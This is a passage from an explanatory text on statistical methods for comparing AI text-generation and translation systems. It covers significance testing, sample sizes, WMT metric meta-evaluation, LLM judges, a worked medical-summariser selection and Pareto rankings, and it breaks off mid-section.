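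The correlations suggest that the first component accounts for a larger share of the variance in ranks. If every pair of the 17 benchmarks had a correlation of 0.73, that share would be (1 + 16 × 0.73) / 17 = 75%. The two analyses used different data, so neither figure is conclusive. Some of the remaining variance reflects real differences between models, and some is noise. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) consider the noise in leaderboard scores substantial. The "Claudiness" in Epoch's title refers to a second component, a profile of strengths and weaknesses typical of Claude models. Researchers have disagreed about the number of factors. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found one.

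A single scale is most useful for following progress over several years. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models all score close to the maximum and are hard to tell apart. Stitching benchmarks together produces a much longer series. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated capability rose in a roughly straight line over time, although the method uses no information about dates or computing power. The same series can reveal an acceleration that no single benchmark lasts long enough to show.

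But comparing models from different years also raises the correlations. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which helps explain why benchmarks correlate highly even when current models differ on them. Suppose a score is the sum of general ability and a benchmark-specific strength with a standard deviation of 3 points. If general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points across several years of models, two benchmarks correlate at 10² / (10² + 3²) = 0.92. Among the current leaders, where general ability might have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the correlation falls to 2² / (2² + 3²) = 0.31. Someone choosing between the top two models would learn more from correlations among recent leading models alone.

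## When scores are close: noise, sample size and meaningful differences

Suppose System A averages 80.5 on a test set of 400 items and System B averages 80.0. Someone choosing between them would want to know whether A would win again on 400 new items, whether readers would notice the difference, and whether another reasonable metric would rank B higher. Each question needs its own evidence. A significance test helps answer only the first, and A's lead can be statistically significant even if no reader would notice it.

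### Comparing two systems item by item

Both systems worked on the same items, so the evaluator can subtract B's score from A's on each item. The gap of 0.5 is the average of these 400 differences. Its standard error, which measures how much that average would typically vary between test sets of this size, is

standard error = standard deviation of the differences / √(number of items).

Suppose system A outscores system B by an average of 0.5 points on 400 test examples, and the per-example differences have a standard deviation of 10. The standard error is 10/√400 = 0.5, so the gap is one standard error above zero. A paired t-test divides the gap by its standard error and computes how often two equally good systems would produce a ratio at least that far from zero. This probability, the p-value, is about 0.32, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 95% interval for the gap runs from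 about −0.5 to 1.5, so the data are compatible with A being better by as much as 1.5 points or B being better by as much as 0.5.

Pairing the two systems' scores on each item removes the effect of some items being harder than others. Suppose each system's scores have a standard deviation of 20, and the two systems' scores correlate at 0.875. The differences have a standard deviation of √(20² + 20² − 2 × 0.875 × 20²) = 10, which gives a standard error of 0.5 on 400 items. An evaluator who ignored the pairing would get a standard error of 1.41 and would need eight times as many items for the same precision.

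When tasks are scored pass or fail, the significance test depends only on tasks that one system passes and the other fails. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.2 on GDPx, in the previous section, came to about six of 206 tasks. With one attempt per task, the p-value is 0.33 if Astra alone solved 16 tasks and Fable alone solved 10, but 0.03 if Astra alone solved six and Fable alone solved none. Readers can't tell from the two totals which case occurred, which is a good reason to publish results for every task.

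### The paired bootstrap

BLEU is not an average of segment scores, so it gives no list of differences to put into a t-test. For BLEU, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, used the bootstrap instead, which works for any metric that can score a set of outputs:

1. Draw 400 items at random from the 400 in the test set, putting each one back before the next draw. Some items come up several times, and about 37% don't come up at all.
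2. Score both systems on the same drawn items and record the gap.
3. Repeat the first two steps at least 1,000 times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the recorded gaps. The rest cover a 95% interval, and if it excludes zero, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

If five items have differences of 4, −1, 0, 3 and −2, the observed gap is their mean, 0.8. One draw might contain the first item twice, the second not at all and the others once, which gives (4 + 4 + 0 + 3 − 2)/5 = 1.8. Another might contain the second and fifth items twice each and the third once, which gives −1.2.

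In the example with 400 items, A would lead in about 84% of the draws, which is short of the about 97.5% required for significance at the 5% level.

Both methods assume that the items are independent, but segments from the same document often aren't. At WMT25, according to Kocmi and colleagues, all 85 English literary segments came from two chapters of one story, so a system that handles the narrator's style badly will lose points throughout. Suppose the 400 items come from 40 documents with ten segments each, and differences within a document correlate at 0.1. The standard error then rises by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.1) = 1.38, from 0.50 to 0.69. Drawing whole documents in the first step of the bootstrap accounts for this correlation, provided there are enough documents. Neither method accounts for randomness in the systems themselves. A system that samples its words would write different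 text on a second run, so the evaluator needs several runs to measure that variation.

### How many items are enough?

For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap at the 5% level, a test needs about

number of items = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / gap)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For a gap of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 10, this gives 7.84 × 400, or about 3,100 items. Doubling the gap to 1 point cuts the number to about 780.

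With only 400 items, the chance of detecting the half-point gap is about 17%. An observed gap has to reach 0.98 to be significant, which is almost twice the true gap. Most small improvements therefore go undetected on small test sets, and those that are detected look larger than they are.

Human evaluation rarely uses samples this large. For the language pairs that used ESA, WMT25 collected 326 to 450 ratings per system. Each translation received two ratings, so this covers roughly 200 translations per system. If the differences again had a standard deviation of 10, the smallest gap with an 80% chance of detection would be about 2 points.

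Automatic metrics can score far more items than human judges can. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) studied systems that summarise news articles. People had judged each system's summaries of 100 of the 11,490 test articles. Using the full test set cut the variance of the automatic system scores by around 99%, about what the standard error formula predicts. The larger sample makes a metric's ranking more repeatable, but it can't correct a metric that ranks the wrong system higher.

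### Testing with several metrics

Suppose two text generators are equally good, and a researcher compares them on five independent metrics, testing each at the 5% level, then reports only the metric with the clearest difference. The chance that at least one test is significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

Real metrics are correlated, which lowers the chance of at least one false positive. That chance would be about 13% if every pair of metrics had results correlated at 0.8, and 5% if all five metrics were identical. The simple Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the five metrics has to reach the 1% level. This keeps the overall rate at 5% or below whatever the correlations are, but detecting the half-point gap on a given metric then takes about 4,700 items instead of 3,100. Naming one main metric in advance avoids the need for the extra items.

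If all five metrics favour A, they support it less strongly than five independent tests would. Mathur and colleagues compared the decisions of five metrics with human ratings on 1,362 pairs of translation systems. Each metric shared more than half of its errors with all four others. BLEU and TER, which counts the edits needed to turn an output into the reference, shared 80% of theirs.

### Rank ranges and clusters at WMT25

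With many systems, a table of pairwise tests is hard to read, so the WMT25 organisers condensed it into a rank range for each system. They sorted the systems by average human score. Starting from a system's own position, they moved up the list until they met one that differed significantly from it, and did the same going down. The positions in between are the rank range. A cluster is a group of systems whose ranges overlap, directly or through other members, and don't overlap with those of any system outside the group. These are the top ten for English–Italian:

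| System | Human score | Rank range | AutoRank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4 | 1–4 | 4.4 |
| GemTrans | 79.4 | 1–4 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.0 | 1–4 | 4.5 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 78.7 | 1–4 | 1.0 |
| CommandA-WMT | 75.5 | 5–7 | 2.6 |
| Mistral-Medium | 73.8 | 5–8 | 7.1 |
| CommandA | 73.2 | 5–10 | 8.4 |
| Claude 4 | 72.1 | 6–10 | 8.4 |
| UvA-MT | 71.8 | 7–10 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.7 | 7–10 | 6.1 |

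The first four systems form one cluster and the other six form a second. Systems in the same cluster can still differ significantly. CommandA-WMT's range ends at 7 because it was significantly better than Claude 4, in position 8. But CommandA didn't differ significantly from either of them, so its range links them in one cluster. We also can't conclude that the top four are equally good, because there may have been too few ratings to separate them.

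A rank range reflects only the uncertainty in one kind of score. Human raters could not separate the top four systems, yet AutoRank put Shy-hunyuan-MT well ahead of the other three. More human ratings would narrow the ranges but wouldn't remove a disagreement between human ratings and AutoRank.

The size of the gap in average scores doesn't always predict significance. For English–Chinese, Algharb scored 88.4 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 88.2, and the difference was significant. In the Italian table, CommandA-WMT led CommandA by 2.3 points, but the difference was not significant. The organisers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which sorts the score differences on individual segments by size and uses their ranks instead of their values. A system that is slightly better on most segments and much worse on a few can therefore come out significantly better with almost no lead in average score.

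Comparing many systems also produces some significant differences by chance. People rated 18 systems for English–Italian, which makes 153 pairs. If all 18 were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about eight significant differences on average, and these would make some rank ranges too narrow.

The choice of texts also affects the size of the gaps. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that people rated only the half of the source texts that the systems had translated most differently. This is a sensible use of expensive ratings, because it is hard to tell which system is better from nearly identical translations. But if two systems are 2 points apart on the selected half and tied on the rest, they are only 1 point apart on the whole test set.

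### Would people notice?

A large enough test set can make almost any difference statistically significant without making it more important. With 40,000 items instead of 400, the standard error in the first example falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and a gap of 0.15 points has a p-value of about 0.003.

To relate metric gaps to human judgement, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, used human ratings of 6,530 pairs of translation systems. For each size of gap, they took the 300 pairs closest to it and calculated how often people preferred the same system as the metric. They then fitted a smooth curve to the results. The table shows the gap needed for three levels of agreement, with COMET scores multiplied by 100:

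| Metric | 70% agreement | 80% agreement | 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 1.39 | 2.34 | never reached |
| chrF | 1.00 | 1.63 | 3.05 |
| COMET-22 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.76 | 1.24 | 1.99 |

How much a one-point lead means depends on the metric. With a one-point lead on CometKiwi-22, people would agree that the higher-scoring system is better more than 90% of the time, but with the same lead on BLEU, they would agree less than 65% of the time.

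The thresholds are averages over very different comparisons. People agreed with a 2-point BLEU gain about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time, close to chance, when different teams had built the two systems. The fitted curve is also smoother than the data. It reaches 80% agreement at 2.34 BLEU, whereas the unsmoothed results reached it only at about 3.5. Almost none of the systems were large language models, so the table may be a poor guide to current ones. Between the systems from 2019 to 2021 and those from 2022 and 2023, agreement had already fallen from 73.9% to 61.3% of pairs for BLEU, and from 84.3% to 74.5% for CometKiwi-22.

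Data from WMT24 allow a stricter test of whether experts' MQM scores for two systems differ significantly. For Japanese–Chinese, a gap of 1.4 BLEU or 2.1 COMET-22 (multiplied by 100, here and in the table) gave 80% confidence that the MQM scores would differ significantly. The next table compares these gaps with the much smaller ones that give 80% confidence that the metric's own difference is significant.

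| Language pair | BLEU: significant on the metric | BLEU: significant for people | COMET-22: significant on the metric | COMET-22: significant for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.97 | 5.4 | 0.43 | 1.8 |
| English–Spanish | 0.93 | 11 | 0.55 | 1.7 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 0.89 | 1.4 | 0.46 | 2.1 |

For English–German, a lead of 2 BLEU would probably recur on new texts, but it is far smaller than the lead needed for 80% confidence that human ratings differ significantly. That required lead is eight times as large for English–Spanish as for Japanese–Chinese, so these numbers can't be assumed to hold for other language pairs. They are unreliable even within the same pair. When each English–Spanish system was left out in turn and its comparisons were predicted from the others, BLEU's precision ranged from 0% to 100%.

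The two sets of thresholds measure different things, which is why COMET-22 can need 0.56 points in one and about 2 in the other. People can prefer the same system as the metric even when the difference in their ratings isn't significant. Significance depends on how many translations they rated, so the WMT24 thresholds would probably fall with more ratings.

A difference can also matter without being noticeable, as with the rare harmful outputs of the medical model in the first section.

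### How one bad system flatters a metric

Researchers usually judge a metric by how well its system scores correlate with human ones. A high correlation seems to justify trusting the metric on close calls, but it may come almost entirely from easy ones. Take five invented systems:

| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 50 |
| 2 | 81 | 50 |
| 3 | 80 | 51 |
| 4 | 81 | 51 |
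| 5 | 40 | 20 |

Among the first four, the correlation is exactly zero. Adding the fifth raises it to 0.999, although the metric is no better at telling the good systems apart.

Mathur and colleagues found this in the results of the 2019 WMT contest. To identify outliers, they computed for each system

z = (human score − median) / (1.483 × median distance from the median)

and removed systems with a z above 2.5 or below −2.5. In the example, the median is 80 and the median distance is 1, so System 5 has a z of −27. The median is a better starting point than the mean here, because the outlier itself would drag the mean down.

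For English–German, removing two outliers from the 22 systems lowered BLEU's correlation with human scores from 0.97 to 0.81. The correlation for YiSi-2, a metric that compares the translation directly with the source, fell from 0.92 to −0.01. Removing outliers can also raise the correlation. For Gujarati–English, BLEU's rose from 0.83 to 0.97 because the one outlier was a system whose BLEU score didn't match its human score. Reporting the correlation both with and without outliers is safer than reporting either alone.

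The contest's organisers had suspected that metrics fail on the best systems, because correlations often collapsed among the top four. Mathur and colleagues showed that the same can happen with any four neighbouring systems. For German–English, BLEU's correlation was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for those ranked first to fourth. The researchers tentatively attributed this to the systems being close in quality, whether good or bad.

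In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) had specialists assess 60 translations by three language models of passages from the ancient Greek physician Galen. Translations of an expository work averaged 95.2 out of 100, while those of a book of drug recipes averaged 79.9, mainly because the models failed catastrophically on two passages full of rare terms. Seven automatic metrics correlated moderately with the specialists' scores only where quality varied this widely, and none could tell the good translations apart. This is the same pattern seen in comparisons of whole systems, although the study compared passages, and only 20 of them.

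In *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*, Deviyani and Diaz (2025) damaged existing translations, for instance by deleting a word or swapping two, and counted how often each metric scored the original higher. The metrics were more accurate on good translations than on poor ones, which is evidence against the idea that they stop working at high quality. The ranking of the metrics also changed depending on which system's output they scored, so a metric's average accuracy may be a poor guide to a particular comparison. The method may explain part of the gap between good and poor translations, because deleting a random word from a very bad translation doesn't reliably make it worse. Spotting damage to a good translation is also easier than choosing between two good translations with different small faults.

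### Correlations among similar summarisers

Deutsch and colleagues measured the problem directly by keeping only pairs of summarisers with similar metric scores. They used Kendall's τ, which, if there are no ties, is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

Over all pairs, ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, had a τ of 0.45 with human judgements in one dataset and 0.73 in another. For pairs less than 0.5 ROUGE points apart, τ fell to 0.08 and 0.0. Recent summarisation papers had reported an average improvement of 0.5 points, so a typical claim of progress rested on a difference with almost no relation to human preference. BERTScore did better, but in the first dataset its τ still fell from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 on the closest fifth.

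These estimates are uncertain. The first dataset's 16 systems form 120 pairs, and about 24 of those pairs scored within 0.5 ROUGE points of each other. With 24 pairs, 13 agreements and 11 disagreements would give a τ of 0.08. The human rankings were also noisy, so some disagreements may be rater errors. Deutsch and colleagues still expect repeated gains in ROUGE to produce better summarisers in the long run, even if many individual gains aren't real improvements.

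They recommend that new human evaluations compare similar systems directly instead of spreading ratings over systems of very different quality. The dynamic sampling that WMT planned for 2026 follows similar reasoning.

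## Choosing metrics before the comparison

An evaluator who chooses metrics after seeing the scores can usually find one that favours their preferred system. Choosing the metrics beforehand prevents this. Evaluators usually base that choice on meta-evaluation, which tests how well a metric's scores or rankings agree with human judgements. This is a sensible starting point, but a metric can do well in such a test and still miss the failures that matter to a particular user.

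### How meta-evaluation works

The segment-level test measures how often a metric agrees with human raters about which of two translations of the same text is better. At WMT25, Lavie and colleagues compared translations only within the same source segment, so a metric got no credit for giving lower scores to translations of harder texts. Raters often give two translations the same score, but most metrics almost never do, so the procedure treats small differences in metric scores as ties. For each metric, it uses the cut-off that gives the highest agreement with the raters.

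At the system level, the simplest measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the metric puts in the same order as people do. If the raters could hardly separate two systems, their ranking of the pair is close to random, but pairwise accuracy penalizes the metric as much for reversing it as for missing a huge difference.

Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which WMT adopted in 2024, takes the raters' uncertainty into account. For each pair of systems A and B, it computes a one-sided p-value from the human scores and another from the metric's scores. A value near 0 is strong evidence that A is better, a value near 1 is strong evidence that B is better, and 0.5 favours neither. The agreement on that pair is

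agreement = 1 − |human p-value − metric p-value|,

and SPA is the average over all pairs. Suppose the human ratings slightly favour A, with a p-value of 0.40, and three metrics judge the same two systems:

| Metric | Its verdict | p-value | Pairwise accuracy | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B slightly ahead | 0.55 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 2 | A clearly ahead | 0.01 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 3 | B clearly ahead | 0.99 | 0 | 0.41 |

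Metric 1 has the highest soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) even though it ranks the two systems in the opposite order from the raters, because its scores, like the raters', give only weak evidence that either system is better. Metric 2 ranks the systems in the same order as the raters, but its scores make the evidence for that ranking look far stronger than the raters' scores do.

An SPA of 0.5 is a poor result, because a metric that always returned a p-value of 0.5, regardless of the systems being compared, would score at least 0.5 on every pair. The choice between the two measures made little difference to scores at WMT25. GPT-4.1 scored 0.849 on both, and most other metrics moved by less than 0.01. But SPA separated the metrics more finely, into 20 significance clusters instead of 10.

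### Which metrics agree best with people

WMT's advice has changed within a few years. *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) was subtitled "Stop Using BLEU". Two years later, *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) still found learned metrics well ahead. The best, an ensemble called MetaMetrics-MT, had an average agreement of 0.725 with expert ratings across three language pairs at both the system and segment levels, compared with 0.589 for BLEU.

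In 2025, BLEU overtook COMET-22. These are averages over the 14 language pairs that had references:

| Metric | Type | Systems (SPA) | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | LLM judge with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| YiSi-1 | Embeddings | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Character overlap | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Word overlap | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | Learned, with reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
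| CometKiwi-22 | Quality estimation | 0.526 | 0.484 |

The best metric for ranking systems was one of the weaker ones for ranking translations of a single text. Someone picking a system should therefore use different results to select a metric than someone flagging bad translations for an editor.

Part of COMET's fall came from systems that had trained on it or on related metrics. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems likely to have done so, COMET-22 rose to 0.770 and BLEU stayed at 0.769, which closed the gap but didn't restore COMET's old lead. The texts were also longer and harder than before, and there were many more language pairs. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and say it needs more analysis.

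The quality of the references also mattered. In three language pairs, raters placed the reference translation well below the best systems. In those pairs, the SPA of overlap and embedding metrics was about 0.15 lower than in pairs with excellent references, while GPT-4.1's was only 0.03 lower. An evaluator with mediocre references has a good reason to avoid chrF, even though its average looks strong.

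By 2026, LLM judges led at both levels, as the WMT26 figures in the section on WMT25 show. But LLM judges vary widely, so an evaluator has to choose a specific model and prompt. *Hy-MT3* reports that a judge built on the older Llama 3.3 70B scored only 0.510 on segments, well below chrF. The best choice may not be expensive, since Machine Translate lists the 2026 metrics paper with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

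The segment scores for 2025 and 2026 aren't comparable, because WMT switched from counting correct pairs to correlating differences in score. The 2026 averages also cover only the eight language pairs that WMT prioritized. These include pairs with Estonian, Icelandic and Northern Sámi as target languages, but not English–German or English–Chinese, so a company that translates into German would need the English–German results.

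### A high average can still pick the wrong system

Twenty systems form 190 pairs. If a metric puts the eighth-best system first and orders the other 19 perfectly, it gets only seven pairs wrong, so its pairwise accuracy is 183/190, or 96%. How much the mistake matters depends on the gap in quality between the best and eighth-best systems. An evaluator who chooses the metric's top system loses almost nothing if that gap is within a point, but it could also be 20 points.

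This kind of loss, called regret, is how much worse the chosen system is than the best one available. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) examines how far a metric's agreement with people limits regret. In an audit of WMT metrics from 2022 to 2025, pairwise accuracy gave a tighter limit than correlation in only 59 of 702 cases. As in the example, this is because pairwise accuracy counts how many systems are better than a wrong pick but ignores how much better they are.

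The problem is worst among strong systems. The top four of the 20 form only six pairs, so a metric could reverse all six and still rank 97% of all pairs correctly. Metrics tend to fail on these close comparisons, as the previous section explained. Anyone choosing between two leading systems should look for a metric's accuracy on pairs of similar quality, preferably in the same language and type of text.

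A metric can also rank systems well but be bad at finding particular failures. Lavie and colleagues tested how well metrics detect catastrophic translations, meaning those a rater scored below 10 out of 100. The last two columns give the F1 score, which is high only if a metric finds most of the catastrophic translations and raises few false alarms.

| Rater | Systems (SPA) | Catastrophes, English–Serbian | Catastrophes, English–Icelandic |
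|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | – | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 74% | 54% |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 73% | 49% |
| TASER-No-Ref | 0.833 | 23% | 45% |
| chrF | 0.789 | 17% | 41% |

Claude 4 and TASER-No-Ref, which prompts OpenAI's reasoning model o3, have the same SPA, even though Claude 4 was far better at detecting bad translations in Serbian, many of which used the wrong script. The detection scores are somewhat optimistic for every metric, because Lavie and colleagues chose each metric's cut-off on the same data they used to score it.

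### Human raters as a baseline

The table also ranks a human, the second rater, alongside the metrics. This rater was the best detector in Serbian, but in Icelandic GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 agreed with the first rater more than the second rater did. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli found something similar in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (2025), when they added human raters to the rankings of earlier WMT contests. The raters did not consistently beat the automatic metrics, and the best metrics often ranked level with them or higher. The researchers advise caution about calling this human parity.

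Noise in human ratings is one reason for caution. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark that includes translation, three people scored the same 300 items, and their scores correlated at 0.69 to 0.72. Suppose each person's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and two people correlate at 0.70. A perfect metric would then correlate with either of them at √0.70, or about 0.84. A metric that reached 0.75 would agree with the first person better than the second person does, yet still be well short of perfect. Agreeing with one rater better than another rater does is much easier than matching the combined judgment of several. Against the average of three such raters, a perfect metric would reach about 0.94.

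Consistency is easier for a machine than for a person, but it can be misleading. The three LLM judges in *M-GATE* correlated with one another at 0.79 to 0.86, but with the first human rater at only 0.59 to 0.70. The judges seem to share tendencies that people don't, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

*Hy-MT3* compares Tencent's TransRubric judge with ten annotators who had majored in English. Each scored 651 translations between Chinese and English, three for each source text. Translation experts then revised the annotators' scores, and the average of the revised scores became the standard. TransRubric ordered 59.9% of the pairs of translations correctly, ranking fourth among the 11 raters. The annotators averaged 54.7%, and the best got 61.3%. With 651 pairs, the margin of error is at least 3.7 points, so TransRubric and the best annotators are effectively tied.

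Tencent's report also calls TransRubric far more consistent than people, because its scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points, compared with 15.6 for the annotators. But the 3.3 measures how much one judge's scores varied over ten runs, while the 15.6 measures how much ten people's scores differed from each other. A judge that made the same mistake in every run would have a standard deviation of zero.

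Human ratings can still serve as the standard, but the evaluator should collect several per text, measure how well the raters agree, and use raters who can recognise the errors in question.

### How much another metric adds

Adding a metric helps only if it contributes information the others don't. *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation* (Colombo et al., 2023) compared metrics by how they rank systems. Automatic metrics, old and new, agreed with one another much more than they agreed with human ratings. Human ratings of one quality also predicted human ratings of another better than all the automatic metrics combined did. An evaluator who reports ten automatic metrics may therefore have little more evidence than one who reports two.

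A second study from 2023, by Ni'mah and colleagues, proposed a "metric preference checklist" for summarisation, dialogue and controlled generation, in which a system must write text with a given property such as a positive tone. The checklist goes beyond correlation by testing whether a metric gives higher scores to the outputs people prefer and whether it can separate systems of different quality. UniEval, a learned metric that scores several qualities, did not always beat simpler metrics, especially in controlled generation. In summarisation and controlled generation, automatic metrics separated the systems better than human ratings did, which is an advantage only if the systems differ in the way the metric indicates.

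### Learning a set of metrics for a new task

For a new kind of text, there may be no meta-evaluation to consult. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMetrics*, build a set of metrics from a description of the task and about 80 pieces of user feedback, such as ratings or thumbs up and down. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model writes 17 candidate judges for the task, most of them built around a single criterion or a rubric.
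2. A search program adds promising metrics from a bank of 48 published ones and narrows down the list.
3. A regression weights the remaining metrics by how well they predict the feedback, keeps the strongest few and fits the weights again.
4. The program reports the chosen metrics with their weights.

For a travel planner, the result was a set of five metrics, led by local culture (24.8%) and accommodation (20.4%).

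The regression, called partial least squares, works with few ratings and many correlated metrics. It rescales every metric to the same spread, then finds the weighted sum that has the largest covariance with the ratings, with the squared weights adding up to 1. Each metric's weight is therefore proportional to its own correlation with the ratings. These weights don't account for overlap between metrics, so the evaluator still has to remove duplicates. Otherwise, two nearly identical accuracy metrics give accuracy too much weight, as they do in a plain average.

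With Qwen3-32B as the judge, AutoMetrics beat every rival that used the same judge or no judge on all five test tasks. On product descriptions, its Kendall's τ with the feedback was 0.382, compared with 0.272 for an ordinary LLM judge. Its lead was much smaller on code completion, where it scored 0.145 and the best published metric scored 0.138. Without ties, a τ of 0.145 means ranking about 57% of pairs correctly, so even the best available set of metrics can be a poor guide. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, AutoMetrics scored −0.034 on travel plans, while the ordinary judge scored 0.199. Both figures are uncertain because that dataset has only 72 rated examples, but a learned set of metrics still needs to be tested on ratings that were not used to build it.

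### Does the metric reward good work?

A metric can correlate with ratings without measuring what raters value. Suppose raters prefer careful summaries, which tend to be longer because they include more facts. Word count then correlates with the ratings, but a developer who optimizes for word count can raise the score by adding padding.

WMT includes "sentinel" metrics to expose this problem. One of them sees only the translation, without the source or a reference, so it can't measure whether the meaning is right. In the 2024 results of Freitag and colleagues, it scored 0.650, ahead of both CometKiwi (0.640) and BLEU (0.589). It presumably does well because good systems tend to write fluent text, but a developer could also get a high score from it with a fluent translation of some other document.

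A direct test of a metric is to change an output in a known way and see how the score responds. Ryan and colleagues measure sensitivity, which is the share of deliberately damaged outputs that score lower than the originals, and stability, which is 1 minus the average change in score after a harmless edit, such as a paraphrase. A useful metric needs both, since one that gave every text the same score would have perfect stability and no sensitivity. The damage should include shortcuts that a developer might take, which for a summariser include padding, copying the opening paragraph and leaving out anything difficult.

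### A worked selection: summarising medical letters

Suppose a hospital wants a tool that summarises specialists' letters for family doctors, and has four systems to choose from. All the numbers below are invented. The project team first identifies the failures that could harm a patient or waste a doctor's time, then finds a measure for each.

| Failure | Measure | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|
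| Wrong drug, dose or diagnosis | Two clinicians check each summary against the letter, and a third settles disagreements | No such error in 300 letters |
| Missing finding or follow-up | Share of required facts in the summary, from a list that clinicians write before seeing any output | At least 85%, then 70% of the score |
| Hard to use in a short appointment | Ratings by family doctors, from 0 to 100 | 30% of the score |

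The team then considers four metrics that are easy to add, and rejects them all. ROUGE mostly measures the same thing as the list of required facts, and its score would barely change if a dose were given as 50 mg instead of 5 mg. BERTScore has the same two problems. Perplexity adds little about readability that the doctors' ratings don't measure better, and a diversity metric doesn't measure any of the failures.

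An LLM judge could save clinicians a lot of time, so the team plants a dose error in each of 100 summaries from a separate set of letters and tests a judge on them. It finds 92 of the errors. That is good enough to help clinicians search for errors, but not to replace the clinicians, because the team wants to exclude any system that makes even one error.

The team first checks each system against the minimum levels, then applies the weights only to systems that pass. It based the weights on how much readability the family doctors said they would give up for more complete summaries. Both scores have a fixed range of 0 to 100, regardless of which systems are compared.

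Before anyone runs the systems, the team writes down the decision rule:

1. Exclude every system that fails a minimum level. If none passes, buy none.
2. Rank the rest by 0.7 × required facts + 0.3 × readability.
3. If the lead is under 2 points, the smallest difference the doctors consider worthwhile, choose the system that includes more of the required facts.

The results are as follows:

| System | Serious errors | Required facts | Readability | Score |
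|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 96% | 90 | 94.2 |
| B | 0 | 93% | 78 | 88.5 |
| C | 0 | 89% | 92 | 89.9 |
| D | 0 | 84% | 97 | 87.9 |

System A has the highest score but made two serious errors, and System D left out too many facts. C leads B by 1.4 points, which is too little under the third rule, so the hospital chooses B.

Without a written rule, this result would be easy to overturn. C scores higher than B if required facts get less than 78% of the weight, and lower if they get more. Supporters of either system could find reasonable weights that made it win, and A's supporters could argue that two errors in 300 letters are tolerable. They may be right, but they should have made that argument before knowing which system would benefit.

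Even with this rule, a sample of 300 letters is too small to rule out rare serious errors. If a system makes none in 300 letters, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1% (the upper limit of a 95% interval is roughly 3/300). A system that makes a serious error in one letter in 200 would pass the test 22% of the time. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, clinicians would have to check about 3,000 letters without finding a serious error. Until then, doctors who use System B should check doses against the original letter.

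## Rankings that allow systems to be incomparable

The hospital team could choose between B and C because it had agreed on weights in advance. Evaluators without agreed weights can still rank some pairs of systems. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. The dominant system has a higher weighted average under any positive weights. If each system is better than the other on some metric, the two are incomparable. A ranking that leaves incomparable pairs unranked is called a partial order.

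### Building a partial order

Suppose four new summarisation systems get these scores out of 100:

| System | Accuracy | Coverage | Fluency | On the Pareto front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 78 | 70 | Yes |
| B | 84 | 86 | 80 | Yes |
| C | 82 | 76 | 68 | No |
| D | 66 | 84 | 96 | Yes |

A and B both dominate C, and the other four pairs are incomparable. The Pareto front consists of the systems that no other system dominates, here A, B and D. D's place on the front means only that it might suit someone who cares mostly about fluency, whereas anyone considering C would do better with A or B. It doesn't make D better than C, which is 16 points more accurate.

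Counting the same quality twice can distort an average, but it doesn't affect a partial order. If a second accuracy metric gave the same scores as the first, each system would still dominate the same systems as before.

A tiny difference on one metric, however, can make two systems incomparable. In the results from *Decoding Decoded*, nucleus sampling scored far higher on coherence and MAUVE than the contrastive search setting that wrote varied nonsense, but it doesn't dominate that setting because it scored 87.6 for diversity and the setting scored 88.0. An evaluator could treat gaps of less than 1 point as ties, but such ties can be inconsistent. If three systems scored 80.0, 80.8 and 81.6, the second would tie with both of the others, but the third would beat the first.

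### Why the front grows with every metric

If the evaluator adds a metric for brevity and C scores best on it, all four systems are on the front. Adding a metric can put more systems on the front, but it can remove one only if that system previously had exactly the same scores as another. The best system on any single metric is also on the front, barring ties, however bad its other scores are, so a program that prints random words could be there because of its diversity score alone.

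If m metrics order the systems independently of one another, the chance that one of two systems dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)^m. The front soon includes almost everything:

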